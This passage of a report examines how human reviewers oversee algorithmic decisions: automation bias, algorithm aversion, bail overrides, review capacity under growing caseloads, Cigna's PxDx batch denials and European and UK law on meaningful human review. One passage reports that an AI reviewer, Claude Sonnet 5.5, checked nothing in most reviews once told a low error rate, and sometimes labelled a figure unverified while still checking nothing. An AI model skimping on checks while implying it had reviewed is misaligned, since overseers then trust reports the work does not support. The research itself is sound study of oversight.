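Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestions, so they don't isolate the harm that the wrong suggestions did. Any improvement from correct suggestions would also widen the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use.

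*Automation bias in action*, a newer experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, compared mammogram readings with and without AI and tracked the readers' eye movements. The ten readers came from the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI missed a cancer and 14 on which it raised a false alarm. When the AI missed the cancer, readers found a median of 39% of the cancers, compared with 71% without AI, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports. A typical reader therefore found five or six of those 14 cancers with AI, instead of ten.

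Eye movements partly explain this. Readers looked at these images less often and for less time when the AI had marked nothing suspicious. To some extent, they had stopped looking for the evidence, rather than seeing it and rejecting it in favour of the AI's opinion. Cases with four or more AI prompts took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

The same habit can help when the software is right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists who read mammograms with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Both experiments are consistent with people searching where the software points, which saves effort and improves results if the cancer is there but makes it easier to miss a cancer elsewhere.

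Experience seems to protect better against false alarms than against omissions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated those scans unremarkable 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% of the time with the false marks. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% either way. These percentages come from only 30 readings in each group, but the difference is plausible because an expert can examine a false mark and dismiss it, while no mark draws attention to an aneurysm the AI has missed.

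Reliance can also grow as a system gives more correct answers. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, gave people chatbot help with reasoning problems as instructions, direct answers or both. People who received direct answers relied on the chatbot more, and they performed worse when it later gave wrong guidance. Dratsch and colleagues also built up trust by starting with ten correct suggestions. A new reviewer at the benefits office has a 60% chance of starting with ten correct recommendations in a row, and a 90% chance if the error rate is 1%. The experiments lasted hours at most, so they don't show how much reliance would grow over a year on the job.

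### Following advice that fits what people already think

Automation bias does not seem to be the whole explanation, because people do not always follow algorithms more readily than other advisers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, describes two experiments on this in the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 participants. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some believed that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In both experiments, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

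But in the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people tend to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. This effect, too, appeared whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. This was soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm that discriminated against people without Dutch nationality. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal, and officials may differ from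 the general public.

People can be selective about which recommendations they follow without relying on a stereotype. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Relying on their own judgement gives some protection against errors, because an officer who knows better will resist a bad recommendation, but it doesn't help when the officer and the system make the same mistake.

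An organisation's overall figures can hide selective adherence. Suppose the algorithm wrongly refuses 100 claimants from each of two groups, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors in one group but only 30% in the other because the refusals seem less surprising. After review, 40 wrong refusals stand in the first group and 70 in the second, even though the algorithm made the same number of errors in each. Managers who see only that reviewers caught 45% of all errors would miss this difference.

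### Ignoring a recommendation that is right

People also reject algorithmic advice that would have helped them, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reports experiments in which people chose whether to bet on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a person. They seemed to forgive human mistakes more easily than the model's.

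The largest recent test with professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also played a game in which they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.

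The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to choose between pairs of these applicants. The recruiters wanted the applicant who would complete more sums, and the bankers wanted the one who would repay more. They could see each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how well their choices turned out. About a third had no AI help. Another third received grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

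| | Average repayment (bankers) | Average number of sums (recruiters) |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the fair model | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Following the fair model every time | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Professionals with the generic model | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Following the generic model every time | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals chose no better than chance, and seeing a model's grades didn't improve their choices. Even when the model gave one applicant a two-grade lead, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the generic model as often as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate.

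The models' advantage is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the researchers used all the applicants' results to build the models and kept none aside for testing. Models usually do better on people whose results were used to build them. The professionals also received no feedback, so they had no way to learn that the models were better at the task, and some said in interviews that the lack of feedback made it hard to judge.

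The figures show that the professionals made too little use of good advice, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the experiment doesn't establish that the professionals objected to algorithms in particular, because nobody received the same advice from a person. They might have ignored a colleague's grades just as often.

The models still influenced the choices. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women. With the fair model, this preference disappeared, and with the generic model, it became a preference for men. The generic model also shifted choices towards Germans and away from Italians. People can therefore ignore an algorithm in most cases and still absorb its bias, because a small effect on each of several thousand choices adds up.

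The professionals also favoured the types of applicant they had said they preferred, and did so to the same extent whether they had the fair model, the generic model or no model. The researchers had worried that a biased person might use a neutral grade as a baseline and discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this.

### Overrides in court

Experiments can test people on tasks at which they have no particular skill, such as guessing how fast a stranger can add, whereas bail judges make their decisions for a living and see things that a risk score leaves out. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether judges' overrides improve on the algorithm, using bail decisions made in one US city from October 2016 onward.

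Nobody can check every override, because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what the defendant would have done. The court can only check overrides in which the judge released someone the algorithm would have detained, by seeing whether the defendant misses a hearing or commits a crime. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to estimate judges' accuracy despite the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random.

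In the detection model, a random override has a sensitivity of zero. If reviewers at the benefits office reversed 5% of recommendations at random, they would correct 25 errors and overturn 475 correct recommendations, leaving 950 wrong results a month, compared with 500 if they accepted every recommendation.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study gives suggestive evidence that they made more use of relevant information the algorithm didn't have, and overreacted less to striking events. The call workers in Allegheny County who resisted mistaken low scores also had information that the tool lacked. But most judges presumably had similar information, so having it is not enough to beat the algorithm.

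How often judges override an algorithm can change even when their skill does not. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that just before a competitive partisan election, the judges facing it became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon after the vote. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so public scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

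A randomised trial is the strongest design for answering the question, and Dane County, Wisconsin, ran one with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random, and decided without them in the rest. Kosuke Imai and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), analysed early data from about 1,900 cases and found that the PSA made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that it led to more lenient decisions for women and harsher ones for men it rated as risky.

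In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues later examined what would have happened if the court had followed the algorithm every time. They found that the recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, but that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. The algorithm would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

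This result does not necessarily contradict the one for the 90% of judges, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues compared many judges in another city and assessed only the decisions in which those judges departed from the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed all the bail decisions in an experiment where very few people made them, so one unusually good decision-maker could account for much of the result. Both teams evaluated decisions by what defendants did before trial, although a judge may also care about whether a defendant will lose a job or a home while in jail. Neither study supports always following the algorithm or always trusting the judge.

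### Whether people and algorithms do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

Results varied widely around this average, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment, on identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination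 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. That fits the detection model, since someone who can't identify a fake review is unlikely to recognise when the AI has misidentified one. This is a problem for organisations, because they usually install an algorithm where they believe it is better than their staff, and adding a person tended to lower the score when the algorithm was better.

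Combinations did worse mainly in decision-making tasks. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, they did slightly better on average, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks and the gain could be due to chance. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested older and often simpler systems than organisations use now. But a stronger AI doesn't necessarily make the combination more successful, because the AI is then also better alone in more situations.

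Combining a human reviewer with an AI may be worthwhile even if the pair is less accurate on average than the AI alone. Average accuracy counts a wrong refusal and a wrong payment equally, but preventing the most harmful errors could justify a few extra harmless ones. Most of the experiments also had a person make the final decision immediately, without a fuller reassessment of doubtful cases. At the benefits office, that reassessment reduces the number of wrong results from 675 to 200.

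### From the laboratory to the office

Laboratory studies can exaggerate the harm automation bias does. To get enough errors to study, researchers include a much higher share of wrong recommendations than most working systems produce. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of the 40 recommendations were wrong, as were 28 of the 60 in the one by Taib and colleagues. Researchers may also choose images that are hard to read. Participants know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, and they usually can't ask a colleague or order another test.

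Other features of an experiment make reviewers look better than they would be at work. Participants who see an AI fail on every third case have good reason to become wary of it, but a reviewer whose AI has a 1% error rate may go a week without seeing it fail. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers in their ordinary workload than in the test session, so a hit rate measured in a laboratory may overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in an office where errors are rare. Reviewers at work also have less time for each case than many participants do.

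The Swedish screening trial measured the overall effect in practice, and radiologists found more cancers with AI support. This is compatible with the experiments, because the overall effect depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose it misses ten of every 100 cancers. If radiologists become 32 percentage points less likely to find those ten, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, they miss about three more cancers. If the software makes them just four points more likely to find each of the other 90, they find between three and four more.

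No such trial exists for benefits claims, and the results could differ there. The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers because women whose cancer a radiologist misses are often diagnosed later. But a family wrongly refused benefits may never apply again, and the records will then still list both the refusal and the reviewer's decision to accept it as correct.

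## What happens to review when the volume of assessments grows

A computer can score 15,000 claims almost as quickly as 10,000, but reviewers' time is limited. The benefits office has 30 reviewers who can each spend 120 hours a month on claims, or 3,600 hours in total. Reviewing 10,000 claims and reassessing the flagged ones takes 3,275 hours, which leaves 325.

Suppose claims rise by half, to 15,000 a month, and the office hires nobody. Reviews would then take 3,750 hours a month and reassessments 1,163, for a total of 4,913 hours, over 1,300 more than the office has. It would need 41 reviewers to do the job as before.

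Applicants using their own AI tools can cause larger jumps than this. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Benefits claims have less room to grow because only so many households are in hardship, but form-filling software could bring in people who would otherwise have given up, many of whom may qualify.

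### Backlog, thinner review or fewer reviews

If the reviewers work as before, they get through about 10,990 claims a month, and about 4,010 join a queue. After six months the queue holds about 24,000 claims, and a new claimant waits more than two months. Each claim still gets a proper check, but a family can lose its home while its claim waits. Because a backlog is easy to see and hard to defend, managers have a strong reason to prefer one of the alternatives.

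The office could shorten each review. After reassessments, it has about 2,437 hours for 15,000 reviews, or 9.75 minutes each instead of 15, if reviewers still flag the same share of claims. Or it could give about 10,990 claims the full 15 minutes and adopt the recommendation on the remaining 4,010 without review. At a 5% error rate, about 200 of those recommendations would be wrong.

Naito writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available. If the load (V × L) grows by a percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity. With the load growing 30% a year, hiring enough staff to double a fixed capacity delays this by only 2.6 years. At that growth rate, the benefits office would use up its present spare capacity in a little over four months.

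This is a theoretical argument with assumed growth rates, and Naito intends it for fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents and academic publishing. But Naito also cites research on what happens when reviewers have less time. Patent examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Once promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

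### How long a check is worth

How much the benefits office loses by cutting reviews to 9.75 minutes depends on how quickly reviewers find errors. Lijo, an independent researcher, models this with search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If someone searches steadily without knowing where to look, the chance of finding an error that is there rises quickly at first and then levels off:

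hit rate after V minutes = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in 15.

Suppose that an error costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes to deal with later if not. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding an error in that minute, multiplied by c − R, comes to more than one minute. If q is the error rate, the best time to stop is:

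V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below q†. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it wastes 600, so q† is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%.

| Error rate of the drafts | Best checking time | Share still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
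| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

The last column barely changes because a reviewer who follows the rule always stops checking at the same level of remaining risk. A better algorithm therefore makes the work faster, but not more accurate until the error rate falls below 0.85%.

The rule only works if reviewers know the error rate. Suppose a reviewer thinks the drafts are ten times more reliable than they are, and the true error rate is above 8.5%. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the share of errors that get through rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. If each error that gets through wastes 600 minutes, the extra errors waste about 46 minutes per draft, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A manager who times the reviews sees the 12 minutes saved, but the errors usually take up somebody else's time. A reviewer who thinks the drafts are ten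 times less reliable than they are loses only about seven minutes per draft.

The benefits office's reviewers catch 60% of errors in 15 minutes, which corresponds to a κ of about 16.4 minutes. In 9.75 minutes they would catch about 45%. Catching fewer errors also means fewer reassessments, but this frees only about 25 seconds for each review. Of the 750 wrong recommendations in 15,000 claims, the reviewers would find 337 and miss 413, compared with 300 found and 200 missed before the increase.

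The number of missed errors has more than doubled, but managers see only the errors that reviewers catch. Caught errors have fallen from 3% of claims to about 2.2%, so the algorithm seems to managers to have improved.

In Lijo's formula, the best checking time does not depend on the number of claims. For the office, 15 minutes is best if missing an error loses about 13.6 hours more than catching it, and 9.75 minutes is best if it loses about 9.9 hours more. If the office shortens its reviews from 15 to 9.75 minutes to clear a queue, it is therefore acting as if missing an error had become over a quarter less serious.

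The model simplifies review by assuming at most one error per draft and no false alarms. It also leaves out the possibility that real reviewers find obvious errors immediately and rarely find the rest. When Lijo tried other search curves, the formula for checking time no longer held, but over-trust still never made the work slower or more accurate.

Lijo's experiment also used AI reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs against company filings by looking up one line at a time. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a planted wrong figure. When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it let no errors through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Warning it not to trust the stated record barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the figure unverified but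 still checked nothing.

The model's instructions stated the penalties for a lookup and for a missed error, so the experiment partly tested whether the model could do the arithmetic. The model also tended to check either everything or nothing, while the formula predicts a gradual adjustment. The results are weak evidence of how a tired caseworker would behave.

### What happened at one software company

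The best data on people reviewing a growing volume of AI-assisted work come from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they are merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

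Output per developer roughly doubled. The number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

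The company saw some of each outcome that the benefits office faces. More changes went in without human review, and more of the remaining reviews were approvals with no comment. Changes written with AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size. The typical reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while their silent approvals doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give, although someone who approved a change silently may still have read the code.

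The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower damage, because their measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code has become harder to maintain.

This reassuring part of the result is hard to apply to decisions about people. Programmers can run automated tests, they see when a program crashes, and they can usually restore the old version. They undo a change when somebody notices a problem. The nearest equivalent at the benefits office is a refusal that a tribunal overturns, and the number of overturned refusals can stay flat simply because refused families don't appeal.

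The finding about capacity comes from one company that paid for unlimited AI tools, but it probably applies more widely. The company's reviewers had professional reasons to care about the code, yet they didn't write more detailed reviews when their load doubled. There is little reason to expect benefits staff to do better through effort alone.

### Cigna's denials

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described much less thorough review at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. A system called PxDx, for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of conditions for which Cigna considered the treatment appropriate. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

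According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is about 104 doctors working 120 hours a month for those two months. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

Cheap review can create volume as well as being a response to it. Cigna's doctors had not fallen behind on a growing caseload. Former executives said the company had paid many small claims because processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars. Once a denial cost almost nothing, those claims were worth denying. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

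Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it never stopped anyone from getting care, because the reviews took place after treatment. The documents don't show how many denials were wrong, and some of the tests may well have been unnecessary.

Appeals wouldn't reveal the error rate either. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, which would leave 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unexamined. One patient who persisted was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. A congressional letter to Cigna, which ProPublica also reported, cited a reversal rate of about 80%, but that was for requests for approval before treatment, not for PxDx.

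Six patients brought a class action in California in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that three of them could not sue over PxDx. Cigna had produced evidence that the system never handled their claims, and they had none to the contrary. Patients often can't tell how an insurer reached its decision, which is another reason to expect few appeals. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go forward because Cigna's own terms called for a doctor to evaluate the need for care.

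No court has yet decided how Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the parties filed in August, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Two patients remain as plaintiffs, and the court has scheduled the California trial for November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

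State legislatures have acted sooner, passing seven new laws this year on insurers' use of AI, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (Macasero, 2025) describes California's law, in force since January 2025, which bans denials based solely on AI. That wording leaves room to argue about whether a simple matching list counts as AI. Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is even an "algorithm".

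Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, avoids that argument. According to the American Medical Association, earlier drafts focused on AI, but the final version requires a medical director to review each denial individually, whatever produced the recommendation. Indiana's law covers any automated tool. A person must review the patient's medical record before an insurer relies solely on such a tool to downcode a claim (pay for a cheaper service than the one billed), according to Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions*.

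Requiring doctors to review each case makes denials more expensive. An insurer can respond by hiring more doctors, denying fewer claims, or asking its doctors to sign faster. Maryland's law may make fast signing easier to detect. According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*, it requires insurers to report adverse decisions every quarter and allows the state insurance commissioner to investigate significant increases. A regulator who also knew how many doctors an insurer employed could estimate how long each review took on average.

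### What a low override rate can mean

Regulators might also count overrides, but the counts are hard to interpret. In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), the digital rights group Panoptykon cited official figures showing that advisers in Polish job centres overrode the algorithm's category in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

Suppose the benefits office's reviewers overrode 0.6% of recommendations, all correctly. The algorithm could have been wrong 1% of the time, with reviewers catching 60% of its errors, or wrong 5% of the time, with reviewers catching only 12%. In 10,000 claims, the office would miss 40 errors in the first case and 440 in the second.

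The Polish advisers' heavy workloads and the pressure from some managers make something like the second explanation more likely. To settle the question, somebody would have had to reassess a sample of the cases where the adviser agreed with the algorithm.

A growing caseload also gives reviewers a reason to agree with the algorithm. At the benefits office, each flag leads to another hour of work. If reviewers flagged half as many of the 15,000 monthly claims, the office would save about 580 hours a month, and managers anxious about the queue might take this for efficiency.

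### Choosing which cases to review

An organisation that can't review everything properly can try to pick the cases where review will do the most good. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing this on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people out of work or on low incomes. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, a machine learning model helps choose claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme that looks for fraud and incorrect payments. Staff still decide each selected claim.

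The Administrative Fairness Lab found that only 21% of the reviews identify a payment error. The other 79% take up officials' time and can cause considerable stress to people who have been paid correctly. A model that found the same errors with fewer reviews would help both groups.

The benefits office could gain in the same way. Suppose it can identify 5,000 of its 15,000 claims where only 1% of the recommendations are wrong. It adopts those recommendations without review, and its reviewers spend the usual 15 minutes on each of the other 10,000, which include 700 errors. This takes 3,385 of the 3,600 hours available, including reassessments.

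| Claims reviewed | Minutes per review | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15,000, with 41 reviewers | 15 | 300 |
| All 15,000, with 30 reviewers | 9.75 | 413 |
| 10,990 chosen at random | 15 | 420 |
| 10,000 chosen well | 15 | 330 |

Reviewing a random selection of claims is about as bad as rushing through all of them. Choosing the claims well works much better than either and comes close to the result of adding 11 reviewers.

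The table overstates how much time selection saves because it assumes that every review takes the same time. The claims that are safest to skip are probably also the quickest to review. If the 5,000 skipped claims would have taken nine minutes each and the others take 18, the average is still 15, but skipping a third of the claims saves only a fifth of the review time. The office would then need 3,885 hours, which is more than it has. Its reviewers would also spend all day on difficult files, with fewer reminders of what an ordinary claim looks like.

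A more serious objection is that nobody sees the errors in the claims that the office skips. The office might review only scores of 4 and 5 because it considers cases near the threshold the most doubtful. But a claimant with no children and almost no savings would lose 3 points if a clerk wrongly recorded her rent as low. She would score 2 instead of 5, and the office would refuse her without anyone opening her file. A family with large medical bills, which the formula doesn't count, may also score well below 4. If the office selects claims for review using the same information as the score, it will tend to miss the same things.

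The reviewers' results won't show that the selection has failed. If the skipped claims have an error rate of 4% rather than 1%, the office misses 200 errors there and another 220 among the claims it reviews, for a total of 420, the same as if it had chosen which claims to review at random. Reviewers would report fewer errors than expected, which managers could easily take as good news.

The office can find out only by auditing claims it would otherwise skip. Lijo calculates that an organisation needs 352 consecutive audits without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. For a limit of 1%, it needs about 300 audits, which would take the benefits office 300 hours at an hour each. Even if the true error rate were 0.5%, the office would complete 300 audits without finding an error less than a quarter of the time. A single round of audits also can't detect errors that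 appear after the rules or the applicants change.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go in without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer look at. Deciding in advance at least creates a policy that others can challenge. Tired reviewers who skim are also choosing which cases get attention, but nobody has agreed to or recorded their choices.

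Selection can also be unfair to the people selected. The Administrative Fairness Lab says the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The cause could be real differences in error rates or a fault in the tools, and past reviews may not show which. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claims with an error rate of 5%, and the department reviews 2,000 claims from one and 500 from the other. It will find about 100 errors in the first group and 25 in the second. A model that learned from those totals, without adjusting for the number of reviews, would keep selecting the first group four times as often.

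The department keeps some of its selection criteria confidential to protect the benefit system from fraud, so claimants can't check whether this is happening. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, has said the department will consider alternatives if the model doesn't perform as expected. To judge the model's performance fairly, officials would need to review some randomly chosen claims as well as the ones the model selects, and compare how many errors they find in each group.

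## What the law counts as real human review

Suppose the benefits office adopts the recommendations on 5,000 of its 15,000 monthly claims without review. Those decisions are clearly automated. Whether the other 10,000 are also automated depends on what the reviewers do, because a reviewer who approves whatever the system recommends contributes little to the decision. Several laws therefore treat a decision as solely automated if a person's part in it was only nominal. The office would then owe the claimant extra duties, and in the EU it might be breaking the law by deciding the claim that way.

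In August 2026, the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €825 million, almost 2% of its worldwide turnover, because its system automatically suspended drivers who had low ratings or whom it flagged for suspected fraud. Uber has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). The regulator found that no person had assessed the cases, so it didn't have to decide how much review is enough.

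### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Refusing somebody a hardship allowance has such an effect. An organisation may still decide this way if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

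The article covers only "solely" automated decisions, but European regulators said in joint guidance from 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid it simply by having an employee approve each one. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* quotes this guidance, which requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must weigh the recommendation alongside the other relevant information.

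The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data she said was wrong. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

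The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges reasoned that applicants would otherwise lack protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have no duty to do so.

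Putting an employee at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. But the judgment sets no numerical threshold for strong reliance, and frequent agreement with a score doesn't prove that staff followed it blindly. A court would need to know what the reviewers looked at and what they did when a file contradicted the score.

### The British rule since February 2026

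The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened this part of it. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The parallel rule for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same words. Under that rule, anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The phrase "in the taking of" seems to exclude people who act earlier, such as the policy staff who chose the benefits office's weights, or later, such as an official who hears an appeal.

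An organisation that makes solely automated decisions with significant effects must tell people about these decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. These duties would apply to the 5,000 claims the benefits office doesn't review. Reviewing the other 10,000 leaves its staff 215 hours a month. If each challenge took an hour, they could deal with challenges to about 4% of the unreviewed claims.

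Stricter conditions apply if a solely automated decision uses sensitive information such as health data. If the benefits office added medical bills to its formula, the score would miss fewer families in hardship, but the office might then need explicit consent or specific legal authority to decide claims without meaningful review.

The British approach removes one motive for token review, which is to get around a ban on solely automated decisions. Where the law permits these decisions with safeguards, an organisation can admit that a computer decided and save its staff's time for people who object. However, this protects only people who know they can object and have the time and confidence to do so.

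The details depend partly on the UK privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which became the Information Commission in September 2026. The ICO's draft guidance on the new articles is *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Under the draft, human involvement must still be active rather than token, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*.

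The draft also seems to place the decision later in the process than the SCHUFA judgment does. The ICO's *What is ADM* gives an insurance example in which calculating a risk score is profiling, and setting a premium from it without meaningful human involvement is the automated decision. Under SCHUFA, the score can itself be the decision. UK courts may consider that judgment but don't have to follow it, because the EU court issued it after Brexit.

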